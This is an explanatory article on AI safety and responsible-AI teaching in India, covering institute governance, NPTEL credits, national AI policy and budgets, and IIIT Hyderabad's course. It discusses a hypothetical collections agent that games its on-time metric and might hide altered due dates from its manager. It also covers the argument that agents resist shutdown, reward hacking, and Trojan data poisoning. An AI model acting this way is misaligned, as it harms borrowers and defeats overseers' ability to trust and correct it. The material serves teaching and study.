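# Responsible and safe AI teaching at Indian universities and institutes

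## Indian institutes, online courses and the two kinds of AI risk they teach

Responsible AI is the study and practice of building artificial intelligence that is fair, accountable, private, transparent and safe in use. In India the phrase is also the usual title of a university course on what can go wrong with AI. Most such courses cover machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They also cover the harm that poor examples cause, such as when a lender's software turns down good borrowers or a medical model fails on patients unlike those in its data. A few courses also cover AI safety, the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other serious harm from AI systems. These risks include the possibility that very capable systems will act against the wishes of the people who run them.

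Which of these topics students learn depends a good deal on where they study, because some Indian institutes write their own syllabuses and thousands of colleges do not.

### Who decides what a course contains

The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) are the central government's leading engineering institutes, and Parliament has declared them "institutions of national importance", a legal status under which each grants its own degrees and answers to its own statute. Under IIT Kanpur's text of the *Institutes of Technology Act, 1961*, two bodies inside each institute control teaching. The Board of Governors institutes courses of study. The Senate, made up mainly of the institute's professors, maintains standards of instruction and makes the ordinances that set the courses for each degree, though the Board can modify or cancel those ordinances. In effect, an IIT professor who wants to spend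 a term on the safety of language models only has to persuade colleagues.

The Indian Institute of Science (IISc), a research institute in Bengaluru, has much the same freedom as a "deemed university", which can award degrees in its own name. The central government grants this status on the recommendation of the University Grants Commission (UGC), the national regulator of universities.

The initials IIIT refer to different kinds of institute. The Ministry of Education's list of *IIITs* begins with five institutes, in Gwalior, Allahabad, Kancheepuram, Jabalpur and Kurnool, followed by a separate group "in PPP mode", meaning public-private partnership. For institutes under *The Indian Institutes of Information Technology Act, 2014*, the Senate specifies the "broad academic content" of each course. IIIT Hyderabad, which teaches one of the fullest courses on AI risk in the country, is a different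 kind of body, and its first "I" stands for "International". It describes itself as neither government nor private. Its *At a Glance* (2026) describes an autonomous university that began in 1998 as a not-for-profit partnership and had 2,605 students in July 2026. The state government supplied land and buildings, but the institute has always paid its own running costs. It has been a deemed university since 2001.

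Far more engineering students study in ordinary colleges than in the IITs. Jahanvi Choudhary and Niranjana S Menon of PRS Legislative Research, a policy institute in New Delhi, counted 8,489 technical institutions and 1,290 universities as of April 2026; there are 23 IITs. In *The Viksit Bharat Shiksha Adhishthan Bill, 2025* (2026), they explain that these colleges award degrees in the name of the university they belong to. In engineering that is often a state technical university, such as Kerala's, whose academic bodies write one syllabus for all its colleges. A lecturer who knows a great deal about AI safety may therefore have no slot in which to teach it. Two regulators oversee the universities. The UGC sets minimum standards of instruction, and the All India Council for Technical Education (AICTE) controls matters such as new programmes and the number of places.

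This arrangement may change, because the government's Bill would replace both regulators with a single commission and bring the IITs under it. Choudhary and Menon warn that the IITs could lose some of their academic autonomy, although the Bill allows the commission to write regulations protecting it. In August 2026, the parliamentary committee examining the Bill asked for more time (Shukla, 2026, *VBSA Bill*).

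Every student in a degree programme must pass its core courses, but students choose their electives from a list. This affects how many of them learn about AI risk. An hour on fairness in a core machine learning course reaches the whole class, while a full elective on the subject reaches only the students who sign up.

### How NPTEL and SWAYAM work

Students at affiliated colleges can take an IIT professor's course through the National Programme on Technology Enhanced Learning (NPTEL) and count it towards their degree. Seven IITs and IISc started NPTEL in 2003, with central government funding, to put lectures online. About ten years later it began to offer courses with certificates, which now run on SWAYAM (Study Webs of Active Learning for Young Aspiring Minds), the education ministry's platform for online courses.

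The courses last four, eight or twelve weeks and follow a format described in NPTEL's *About Us*. Professors record the lectures in advance, and each week NPTEL releases about three hours of video and a graded assignment. Teaching assistants answer questions on a forum. Anyone may enrol for free, without a college place. Learners who want a certificate must pay Rs 1,000 and sit a supervised exam, usually at a test centre. Students at partner colleges can get some of the fee back. In early 2026, for example, RGUKT Basar promised its students a refund of Rs 500 if they passed, for one course at most (*NPTEL Examination Registrations*, 2026).

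Learners usually need at least 40 per cent on both the assignments and the exam to pass. In *Responsible & Safe AI Systems*, the main NPTEL course on AI risk, Kumaraguru, Ravindran and Rajkumar (2024) gave the assignments 25 marks, counting each learner's best eight out of twelve, and the exam 75. Someone who scored all 25 marks on the assignments and 29 in the exam would have had 54 out of 100 but no certificate, because the exam required 30.

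SWAYAM's *NPTEL* page shows 9,313 completed courses, 37.9 million enrolments, 7.56 million exam registrations and 4.89 million certificates. Roughly one enrolment in eight has led to a certificate. Most of the drop-off comes before the exam, since only a fifth of enrolments lead to an exam registration. That share was higher in January–April 2026, when NPTEL offered 973 courses and drew 3.68 million enrolments and 1.26 million exam registrations, about one for every three enrolments. IIT Madras (2026) gives the same figures and reports exams in more than 200 cities. The July term grew to 1,055 courses, 132 of them new, according to Careers360's *NPTEL Exams July 2026* (2026).

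These totals count enrolments, not people. S. Henry Kishore, a college teacher in Coimbatore whom IIT Madras honoured for completing 101 courses, accounts for at least 101 of the enrolments. An enrolment also doesn't show that anyone watched a lecture, so the 11,880 enrolments in the 2024 run of *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* don't show how many people watched its lectures.

Students can count an NPTEL course towards a degree under the University Grants Commission's *Credit Framework for Online Learning Courses* (2021). SWAYAM publishes its list of courses for the coming term by 1 June or 1 November. Within four weeks, each university or college decides which of them it will accept for credit, up to 40 per cent of the courses in a programme in that term. It also names a member of staff to guide the students. According to *Steps for Adopting MOOC Courses through the SWAYAM platform*, after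 the exam the college checks the certificates against the approved list, and the university's controller of examinations enters the credits on the student's transcript.

The same regulations forbid any university to refuse a student credits earned on SWAYAM, but the institution first picks the courses it will accept. On the natural reading, the duty covers only those approved courses, so a student whose college has not approved the AI safety course can pass it and earn no credit towards the degree. UGC's *Credit Transfer* guide suggests that universities use the scheme for electives and for popular subjects in which they have no teachers, and AI risk fits both descriptions.

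The UGC defines a credit as the learning that would take fifteen hours in a classroom, so a three-credit course such as *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* should equal 45 hours. According to its *AICTE FDP* page, NPTEL counts a twelve-week course as 36 hours when college teachers take it as professional training, and assignments and private study presumably make up the difference. This arrangement also lets lecturers learn the subject from the same videos as the students. NPTEL's course list shows that Kumaraguru and colleagues offered their course as an elective, though each student's college decides what place it has in the degree.

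### Fairness and inclusion

A lender in eastern India might take loan applications by voice, using speech software trained on thousands of hours of Hindi and very little Santali, a language with several million speakers. The software mistranscribes what Santali speakers say about their income, and the scoring model treats the garbled answers as signs of risk. If 1,000 people apply in each language and 800 in each group would repay, the lender might approve 760 of those 800 Hindi speakers but only 500 of the 800 Santali speakers, and reject everyone else. This could happen without anyone at the lender planning it, even if the application form doesn't ask about language, caste or tribe.

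Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people. Researchers measure it by several competing definitions. One compares approval rates across whole groups:

P(approved | Hindi) = P(approved | Santali)

Another makes the same comparison only among people who would repay:

P(approved | repays, Hindi) = P(approved | repays, Santali)

The voice lender fails both definitions of fairness. It approves 76 per cent of Hindi speakers against 50 per cent of Santali speakers, and among applicants who would repay, 95 per cent against 62.5 per cent. Better speech data would help on either measure. But if the engineers fixed the speech software and a drought then left only 600 of the 1,000 Santali-speaking applicants able to repay, a lender with perfect foresight would approve 800 Hindi speakers and 600 Santali speakers. That is fair by the second definition, because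 every good borrower gets a loan, but unfair by the first, because the approval rates differ. To equalise them, the lender would have to turn away Hindi speakers who would repay or lend to Santali speakers who would default. Better software cannot remove this conflict, so somebody has to choose between the definitions and defend the choice. A good part of a responsible AI course goes into teaching students to see this.

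Inclusion is a wider aim. It means making AI work for the people it tends to leave out, in India mainly by language, caste, gender, income and region. A lender that offered no service in Santali would exclude people who speak only Santali without making any unfair decisions about them, since it would make no decisions about them at all.

### Alignment and catastrophic risk

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. Suppose the same lender hands its collections to an AI agent, a program that can send messages and change records without a person approving each step. The managers want borrowers to pay off their debts, but they instruct the agent to raise the share of instalments that arrive on time. The agent finds that it can do this by issuing borrowers small new loans the day before an instalment is due, or by moving the due date, so the share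 rises while the borrowers' debts grow.

Kumaraguru and colleagues list this kind of failure as goal misspecification. The developers gave the system a measurable proxy for what they wanted, and it optimised the proxy. More capable systems can make the problem worse because they can try more actions, which makes them more likely to find one that scores well but does harm. Kumaraguru and colleagues also list misgeneralisation, which can occur even when the score measures the right thing. If the agent trained only in cities, where borrowers who answered the phone nearly always paid, it may have learned to get phones answered. Nobody will notice until it works in a district where people answer but cannot pay.

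Neither failure is a catastrophe as long as a manager reads the accounts and switches the agent off. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, through misuse of powerful AI or loss of human control over it. Those who worry about loss of control argue that an agent may try to avoid being switched off, because whatever its goal, it will usually do better if it keeps running, has more money and computing power, and meets no interference. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. On this argument, a sufficiently capable collections agent might hide the altered due dates from the manager to protect its score, although nobody trained it to deceive. The worry grows with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Sceptics doubt that real systems will pursue one goal so consistently for so long. Those who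 worry answer that companies are trying to build agents that do, because such agents are useful.

The two sets of concerns need different evidence. A student with the voice lender's records can measure its unfairness today. There are no records of a system escaping human control on a large scale, so the case for that risk has to rest on smaller failures, experiments and argument.

### Where the two overlap, and what a course title reveals

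Some topics, such as robustness, involve both kinds of risk. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working under unusual inputs or deliberate attack. Santali is an unusual input for software trained mostly on Hindi, so the lender's unfairness is partly a failure of robustness. Kumaraguru and colleagues also teach attacks on superhuman Go programs, which can lose to odd moves that no strong human player would fall for. Safety researchers see these defeats as a warning that high average ability can hide bad failures.

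Interpretability, the study of why a model gives the output it gives, is similarly split between two kinds of work, and a syllabus that lists only "interpretability" could mean either. Tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input, like income or district, pushed a single decision up or down, which a rejected borrower or an auditor could use. Mechanistic interpretability studies the network's internal computations, and it appeals to safety researchers partly because they hope to catch a system that gives acceptable answers for the wrong reasons. Kumaraguru and colleagues cover both, along with critiques of how much transparency can do for safety.

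Misuse ranges from scams that clone a relative's voice to attempts to get help with a weapon. Kumaraguru and colleagues classify misuse as a long-term risk, though voice-cloning scams already happen, and goal misspecification as an imminent risk, alongside bias. It is therefore a mistake to separate fairness and alignment into present and future problems.

Course titles are a poor guide to which kinds of risk a course teaches. "Responsible", the word that the government's own AI policy favours, can cover everything above or only fairness and privacy. "Ethical" may mean moral philosophy or case studies in data protection. "Trustworthy" often covers the same topics as "responsible", with more emphasis on testing. "Safe" is the most ambiguous of the four, since it can refer to a car that brakes in time, a chatbot that declines to insult people, or an AGI that accepts correction. *Responsible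 & Safe AI Systems* groups safety with robustness and reliability among the principles of responsible AI, and puts "Rogue AGI" in a separate list of long-term risks. A course that taught only the principles could therefore accurately use "safe" in its title without covering alignment.

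## What India's national AI strategy says about safety, fairness and inclusion

The government has used the word "responsible" in its AI policy since at least June 2018, when NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. The finance minister had asked NITI Aayog in that year's budget speech to establish a national AI programme, and it responded with a paper of recommendations. It called the paper an "essential pre-read" and deliberately left out costs and execution. Since then the government has published principles, a budget and a set of guidelines for AI, most of them advisory.

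### "AI for All", 2018

NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy, which had the slogan #AIforAll, concentrated on healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport because it thought private companies alone would not deliver what society needed there. In the strategy, inclusion mostly means extending services to people who lack them, such as diagnosis in districts without specialists, live advice for farmers and credit for people whom banks had ignored. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, found in its critique, *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, that the strategy fell short even on these terms because it did not consider how AI could help disabled people, although an earlier government task force had made accessibility one of its ten domains.

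The strategy discusses fairness in a chapter on ethics, privacy and security. NITI Aayog rejects the view that algorithms are neutral because they follow data, since the data may reflect old prejudices. It proposes looking for biases in each application, assessing the damage and reducing it. It also notes that human decisions are biased, so a well-built system might discriminate less than the officials it replaces, but it still wants "much higher standards" of privacy and protection for AI tools. The strategy does not define fairness.

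NITI Aayog's discussion of "security" deals mainly with accidents and who pays for them. It takes aviation as its model, where investigators study every crash and the industry changes its practice. It suggests a negligence test, legal protection for developers who took proper care, and a bar on lawsuits that rest only on "a fear of future damages". This is a reasonable way to make a crop adviser or a credit model safer over time. It is poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because the first accident might be too large to learn from, which is the main reason to work on that risk early.

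NITI Aayog mentioned AGI, which it called "General AI". It reported that most experts thought we were "a long way off" from it, a common view in 2018 that has dated quickly. It still listed General AI as a research topic for new university centres and for an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics organisation. It also mentioned the American company OpenAI's mission of finding a path to safe AGI, and suggested that ethics councils at the new centres write their standards "on the lines of OpenAI charter". The first national strategy therefore touched on concerns about very capable systems, but only by citing OpenAI, and it did not discuss what might go wrong.

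### Seven principles and one exclusion, 2021

NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021), published that February, set out seven principles for managing AI:

1. safety and reliability
2. equality
3. inclusivity and non-discrimination
4. privacy and security
5. transparency
6. accountability
7. protection and reinforcement of positive human values

NITI Aayog derived its responsible AI principles from the Constitution and the laws made under it. In August, two of its staff, Satish and Syal (2021), defined them more fully in *Approach Document for India*, the second part of the series.

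The principle of equality requires AI to treat people "under the same circumstances relevant to the decision equally". For the voice lender, the relevant circumstance is whether an applicant would repay, so the principle is close to the definition of fairness that compares only good borrowers. The principle of inclusivity similarly forbids a system from denying opportunity to a qualified person because of identity, and adds that AI should not deepen "harmful historic and social divisions" based on religion, race, caste, sex, descent or place of birth.

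These demands can conflict, as in the drought example, where approving every good borrower could widen an old gap. Satish and Syal don't say which should come first. They do point out that India lacks reliable proxies for testing a model's fairness, a practical obstacle that a textbook written for American students would probably miss. A proxy is a recorded fact that stands in for a missing one, as a surname might for caste. They also cite a Google finding that 90 per cent of Indian internet users prefer to search in their own languages, while very little online content exists in those languages.

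NITI Aayog limited the study to "narrow AI", meaning systems built for specific problems, and wrote that the broader ethical implications of AGI and superintelligence "are not considered in this paper". The harms it examined were opaque decisions, bias, wrongful exclusion from services, unclear accountability, and breaches of privacy and security. It also considered two effects on society, job losses and malicious psychological profiling.

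Some alignment failures still fall under these principles. Satish and Syal define safety and reliability to mean that AI should work "reliably as intended". The collections agent that inflates its on-time score plainly breaks that rule, but an agent that deceives its manager to protect the score is not the kind of system NITI Aayog chose to study.

### The IndiaAI Mission and its budget

The principles had no funding until 2024. On 7 March of that year the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the central government's main AI programme. PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem* gives the total as Rs 10,371.92 crore (about Rs 104 billion) over five years. MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), the electronics and IT ministry's written answer to a question in Parliament, shows how the ministry divided the money.

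| Part of the Mission | Rs crore | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre (Indian AI models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills (students and laboratories) | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

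"Safe & Trusted AI", the part of the Mission that funds responsible AI projects, tools and guidelines, has a budget equal to a fifth of the amount the ministry reserved for overheads. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, published by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology in March 2026, gives the same figures. By then the Mission had secured more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, compared with the 10,000 originally planned.

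The 0.2 per cent share overstates the neglect of fairness and inclusion, because research on bias needs salaries more than chips and other parts of the budget also help inclusion. For example, a good public dataset in Santali, which would come under the datasets budget, would help the voice lender's customers more than another set of principles. Alignment has no comparable second source of funding. The most likely candidate is FutureSkills, if a doctoral student on a fellowship chooses the subject.

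By December 2024 the ministry had selected eight projects under Safe & Trusted AI, and universities or institutes took part in seven of them. The Telecommunication Engineering Center (TEC), a government body, is a partner in three.

| Who runs it | Subject |
|---|---|
| IIT Jodhpur | Machine unlearning in generative models |
| IIT Roorkee | Synthetic data and other methods for reducing bias |
| National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reducing bias in healthcare systems |
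| DIAT Pune and Mindgraph Technology | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security |
| IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and TEC | Privacy-preserving machine learning |
| IIIT Delhi and TEC | Tools for assessing a model's fairness |
| Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, a toolkit for participatory audits of algorithms |
| Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and TEC | Track-LLM, on transparency and risk assessment for language models |

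Three of the eight are about bias or fairness, and none is about alignment. The closest to alignment are Track-LLM and the work on machine unlearning, which makes a trained model forget chosen material. Researchers mostly want to use unlearning to remove private or copyrighted data, though some hope it can also remove dangerous knowledge.

A second call opened on 10 December 2024. According to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, it drew more than 400 proposals from universities, startups and civil society groups, and the Mission selected five. A shortage of applicants therefore can't explain the small budget. The bureau describes the chosen work as a combination of resilience testing and bias audits. A government release quoted by New Kerala lists the subjects of Safe & Trusted AI as bias mitigation, unlearning, privacy, algorithm auditing, deepfake detection,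 risk assessment and ethical frameworks. Of these, only risk assessment could obviously include catastrophic risk.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Early in 2025 the electronics and IT minister announced an AI safety institute under the same part of the Mission. Britain and the United States already had government bodies with similar names, best known for testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. The Indian announcement, published by the ministry's e-governance division (NeGD, 2025), instead emphasised plans for home-grown research "based on Indian datasets" and suited to the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. The planned research is at least as much about inclusion as about the kind of safety testing done in Britain.

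The institute has a hub-and-spoke structure. The IndiaAI Mission incubates the hub, and universities, research institutes and companies join as partners and take on projects. IndiaAI's call for partners requires each one to set up its own "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". The hub divides the technical work among the cells according to its needs, so a professor who runs a cell does not fully control its research. The table of projects lists the institutes already working under Safe & Trusted AI, and the announcement envisaged partners taking up similar projects. Under the call, the institute must also train "key stakeholders" and prepare India for "next-generation AI systems". The second of these duties is the closest the institute's stated role comes to addressing the risks of very capable AI.

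The ministry, not the institute, chose the eight projects. It had already done so, and had opened the second call, while the government was still consulting industry, academics and civil society on what the institute should be, according to the government's answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), Parliament's upper house. A year after the announcement, the government was still mostly describing plans. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer dated 15 February, lists the AI Safety Institute among the new national institutions that official guidelines recommend establishing, but later describes it as an existing body that needs "adequate resources" to conduct research, draft standards, develop tests and benchmarks, advise regulators and companies, and work with foreign counterparts.

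### The 2025 guidelines and the 2026 summit

Those guidelines are the government's fullest statement on AI so far. They were released on 5 November 2025 and rely on voluntary measures, new institutions and technical tools, according to a law firm's note, *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (AZB & Partners, 2025). LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) reports that a committee under Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras drafted them. His team also contributed to both 2021 papers, according to CeRAI's *Responsible AI Policy*.

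The committee replaced the seven principles of 2021 with seven "sutras", a Sanskrit word for short guiding rules:

1. Trust is the Foundation
2. People First
3. Innovation over Restraint
4. Fairness and Equity
5. Accountability
6. Understandable by Design
7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability

Fairness and inclusion remain central in MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). In his foreword, the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, presents the sutras as a way to turn India's "core commitment to inclusion" into practical measures against algorithmic bias. Under the fourth sutra, developers should avoid discrimination, "particularly against marginalised communities", and actively use AI to include people. Under the second, humans should keep "meaningful control over AI systems wherever possible".

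The treatment of larger risks has changed since 2021. The Press Information Bureau explainer lists six groups of risk: malicious use, bias, failures of transparency, systemic risks from market concentration and geopolitical instability, loss of control, and threats to national security and critical infrastructure. The committee also recommends mandatory human oversight "in sensitive and critical sectors" to guard against loss of control, though the guidelines otherwise lean on voluntary frameworks.

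The committee seems to have in mind something like a power grid or a hospital, where an operator must be able to overrule the software. Oversight works there if the operator can see what the system is doing. An agent that misleads its overseer is harder to oversee, and requires methods of checking what it is really pursuing. The explainer's other risk measures are useful but are not alignment research. They include an India-specific risk framework, a national database of AI incidents, voluntary safeguards, and transparency, fairness and security "by design".

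Two choices in the guidelines push attention towards present harms. The third sutra puts "responsible innovation" ahead of "cautionary restraint", all other things being equal, and the committee wants the Indian risk framework to rest on "empirical evidence of real-world harms". The committee has a fair case, because existing laws cover many risks, Indians already encounter biased systems and deepfakes, and a government with limited staff should begin with harms it can count. But a rule that considers only recorded harms will rank bias above loss of control until a large-scale loss of control has happened. The committee partly allows for this by including scenario planning for future risks and new laws for new capabilities in its long-term plan.

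India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit is part of an international series that began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and the 2025 meeting in Paris had already dropped "safety" from the title. The government used the New Delhi summit to promote the guidelines and the Mission's figures for chips, datasets and students. According to SuperKalam (2026), an exam-preparation service that summarised a government release in July, the summit's results included the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments and a guidance note on AI governance. The industry calls the most capable models "frontier" models, and these are also the ones that worry researchers who study catastrophic risk.

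### What the government asks of universities

In 2018 NITI Aayog proposed centres of research excellence at IISc, the Indian Statistical Institute and leading IITs and IIITs, at Rs 50 crore to Rs 100 crore each. It also proposed national fellowships to keep doctoral students in India, funded chairs for professors, and one-year bridge courses in AI for postgraduates from other fields. To make up for the shortage of qualified teachers, it recommended online courses that carry credit, with SWAYAM as a start. Its only concrete suggestion about what students should learn about risk was that schools and colleges teach privacy rights.

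Satish and Syal went further in 2021, setting out the most detailed official thinking on responsible AI courses. They wanted AI ethics teaching to begin in school computing classes and continue through undergraduate and postgraduate degrees, where students would learn to anticipate and address ethical problems. The courses could stand alone or form modules within computer science subjects. They wanted these courses to cover social as well as technical questions, including arguments that "vigorously debate the creation of these technologies". Such a course could ask whether anyone should build AGI, although the same series had left AGI out of its analysis.

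Satish and Syal also saw that many colleges had no one to teach such a course. Few engineering institutions in India teach philosophy or social science alongside engineering, so they suggested guest lecturers, cooperation between universities, and a common responsible AI curriculum on SWAYAM and NPTEL. Three years later, Kumaraguru and colleagues first ran *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* on NPTEL, though the timing alone doesn't show that the recommendation led to the course.

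Nearly all the recommendations in these paragraphs are worded with "may". Ethics "may" be added to school courses, and responsible AI "may" be added to the model curriculum, which a regulator's colleges can use as a template for their syllabuses. The only "must" about content is that courses extend beyond the technical, but no institution has to offer those courses. Satish and Syal also proposed that the government consider requiring applicants for AI research grants and fellowships to submit a statement of social impact, and that institutes extend their ethics review boards to AI. These proposals would affect researchers sooner than undergraduates.

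The IndiaAI Mission funded students but did not change the content of their courses. FutureSkills has 43 times the budget of Safe & Trusted AI. In December 2024 MeitY reported yearly fellowships for 400 BTech and 500 MTech students at AICTE-recognised colleges, and said it had asked the top 50 research institutes to take on new PhD fellows. By February 2026 the government said it was supporting 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students, alongside 570 data laboratories in smaller cities. The ministry described the undergraduate and master's awards as for students working in AI, with no condition about responsible AI. The laboratories teach data annotation, data curation and basic applied skills. Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission Strengthens AI Driven Governance through Collaboration and Innovation* includes "industry-aligned curricula" among the aims of FutureSkills,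 and a curriculum that follows employers' demand will cover auditing tools before AGI.

Most of the training the 2025 committee recommends is for people outside universities. It calls for public awareness campaigns, courses for officials who buy and regulate AI, police training on AI-enabled crime, and more training places in vocational institutes and smaller cities.

None of this prescribes what a university course must contain, so a professor can spend a whole term on caste bias and none of it on alignment without going against the policy. Policy can still affect teaching indirectly. A lecturer preparing a class on fairness can use official principles, Indian examples and tools that public money is helping to build. For a class on loss of control, the policy offers only one entry in a list of risks and a recommendation for human oversight, so the lecturer will have to find readings elsewhere.

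## The campus course at IIIT Hyderabad

Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, a professor of computer science at IIIT Hyderabad, drew much of the material for "Responsible and Safe AI Systems" from foreign courses. In IIIT Hyderabad's *Syllabus for Courses of Spring 2026* (2025), he names three that inspired it: the alignment course of AI Safety Fundamentals, an online course on machine learning safety, and an AI safety course at Princeton University. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, recommended a $7,000 grant for the course after inviting applications from people who wanted to develop courses on subjects it supports, according to its *International Institute of Information Technology Hyderabad AI Systems Course*. It classed the grant as part of its work to build a community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risk.

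### Credits, prerequisites and marks

The course first appears in IIIT Hyderabad's *Syllabus for Courses of Spring 2024* (2023), with a placeholder for its course code, which is now CS7.405. IIIT Hyderabad's *Lecture timetable for the courses of Spring 2025* (2024) lists two 85-minute classes a week, on Monday and Thursday afternoons. The course was offered again in Spring 2026. It carries four credits and is open to undergraduate, master's and doctoral students in every programme.

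IIIT Hyderabad's *Course offerings in 2025-26 Semester II (Spring)* (2025) lists the campus course as an elective. The AI courses in the core group for master's students that term are Statistical Methods in AI and Computer Vision. The institute caps some electives, such as Applications of Language Models at 25 students and Cognitive Neuroscience at 80, but lists no limit for this one.

In 2024 the course had no prerequisites, only a recommendation that students first take machine learning, language processing or computer vision. By 2026 Kumaraguru preferred students who had passed at least one of nine listed courses, most of them in machine learning or language processing, and who knew PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. A student of law or the humanities could in principle still enrol, but would find the coding assignments difficult.

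The project counts for half the marks, with 30 per cent for the work itself, 12 for a report, and 4 each for a blog post and a video. Assignments and class activities make up another 30 per cent and quizzes the remaining 20. These weights, which Kumaraguru calls indicative, include no final exam.

### A responsible AI course without fairness

Kumaraguru's course covers "potentially catastrophic harms from modern AI", such as misuse, deception and toxicity. Indian courses with "responsible" in the title usually cover fairness, but he says "We will not cover fairness, privacy, inequity concerns" because a colleague, Sujit Gujar, already teaches a course called Fairness, Privacy and Ethics. He also distinguishes his course from Shatrunjay Rawat's Values, Ethics and AI, which is about how designers should keep human values in mind, while his is about how to make sure that future AI does not violate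 those values.

The exclusion isn't quite complete. His first module lists bias among the imminent risks and fairness among the techniques students will learn about, so they presumably hear what the problem is before the course moves on. A teaching assistant on the 2024 edition simply calls it "a course on AI safety" in a short note titled *Responsible and Safe AI systems*. The assistant helped design the content, ran tutorials, and set and graded an assignment.

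Precog, Kumaraguru's research group, works on fairness, so lack of interest in the subject does not explain the choice. In slides from May 2024 that share the course's title, Kumaraguru listed the group's current subjects as bias, machine unlearning, consistency, fairness and privacy. Precog also has a joint project with IIT Madras on language models for the law, including models that predict court judgments. The Centre for Responsible AI's *Legal AI* explains that such models pick up social biases from their training data, and that most research on the problem assumes a Western setting.

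Dividing the subject between colleagues makes sense on a campus with enough faculty, if students can take both halves. In Spring 2026 the institute offered neither of the two courses Kumaraguru points to, though they may run in the other semester. The nearest substitute that term was AI and Human Rights, a two-credit, half-semester course. Its 2024 outline included the effects of AI on underprivileged people and India's national AI strategy, neither of which appears in Kumaraguru's syllabus.

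### Risks, robustness and transparency

The first module covers the growth of AI abilities over the past five to ten years and the main risks. Tutorials revise deep learning and introduce reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. One tutorial is still called "Boosting Productivity with ChatGPT/Bard", although Google renamed Bard in early 2024. The topics of all five modules are the same in the 2024 and 2026 syllabuses, so they are a better guide to the course's structure than to what students read in a given year. Kumaraguru sets no textbook and shares slides, papers and reports during the term, so he can change the readings without changing the official entry.

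Kumaraguru also lists eight possible guest lecturers, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who works on mechanistic interpretability; Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI; Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; and Ethan Perez of Anthropic. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras is the only one at an Indian institute. The same names appeared in 2024, so the list is better evidence of whose work he values than of who came.

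The second module, on adversarial robustness, begins with tail risks, which are rare events with severe consequences. A system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time still makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and the average doesn't reveal whether those mistakes are trivial or deadly. Students then write attacks and defences themselves. Suppose an image classifier has parameters θ, and x is a photograph whose correct label is y. The loss L is a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. An attacker looks for a small change δ to the photograph:

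maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss. An attacker can keep θ fixed and change the picture to raise the loss, often making the classifier wrong with a change that a person would not notice. In adversarial training, a common defence, developers generate such pictures and teach the model their correct labels. This works best against the kinds of attack that the developers thought of, so it would help less against a Go opponent, who may play any legal move.

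The module also covers Trojans, which attackers plant in the training data. Someone might add a few hundred photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker, all labelled as speed limits. The finished model reads ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but misreads any sign with the sticker. Kumaraguru then covers what such attacks imply for future AI. The two topics are linked because a Trojan gives researchers a small, deliberate example of a model that behaves well under test and badly afterwards.

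One way to catch such a model is to look inside it, which is the subject of the third module, on transparency. Probing is the simplest method it covers. Researchers train a small classifier on a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to see whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether the model "knows" that a statement is false. A successful probe shows that the information is there, though the model might make no use of it. Representation engineering can test that by intervening. Researchers might compare the activations behind honest and dishonest answers, take the average difference v, and add some multiple of it to the activations h while the model runs:

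h′ = h + αv

If the answers become more honest, v affects behaviour. Students also learn mechanistic interpretability and model editing, which changes particular facts stored in a network, and they apply these techniques in an assignment. The module also covers critiques. One worry is that a partial explanation may reassure an overseer who ought to be alarmed, because a probe for dishonesty can only be as good as the examples researchers used to build it.

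### The argument about artificial general intelligence

The fourth module covers what AGI is, when it might arrive and why it might be dangerous. One reason for concern is emergent capabilities, abilities that large models have and smaller ones seemed to lack. If abilities can appear suddenly, tests on this year's model may miss what next year's can do. Part of the suddenness can come from scoring, which can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model must get every step right. At 50 per cent accuracy on each step it solves about 0.1 per cent of problems, at 70 per cent about 3 per cent, and at 90 per cent about 35 per cent. The jump in problems solved still matters to anyone relying on the model to fail, but measuring accuracy on each step would have given some warning.

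The rest of the argument concerns what a capable system would try to do. It starts with goal misspecification, which Kumaraguru introduces in the first module as an imminent risk. BlueDot Impact's *Resources*, from the organisation behind AI Safety Fundamentals, calls the same problem "reward misspecification": training methods often unintentionally give high rewards to unwanted behaviour. Exploiting this mistake is called "reward hacking".

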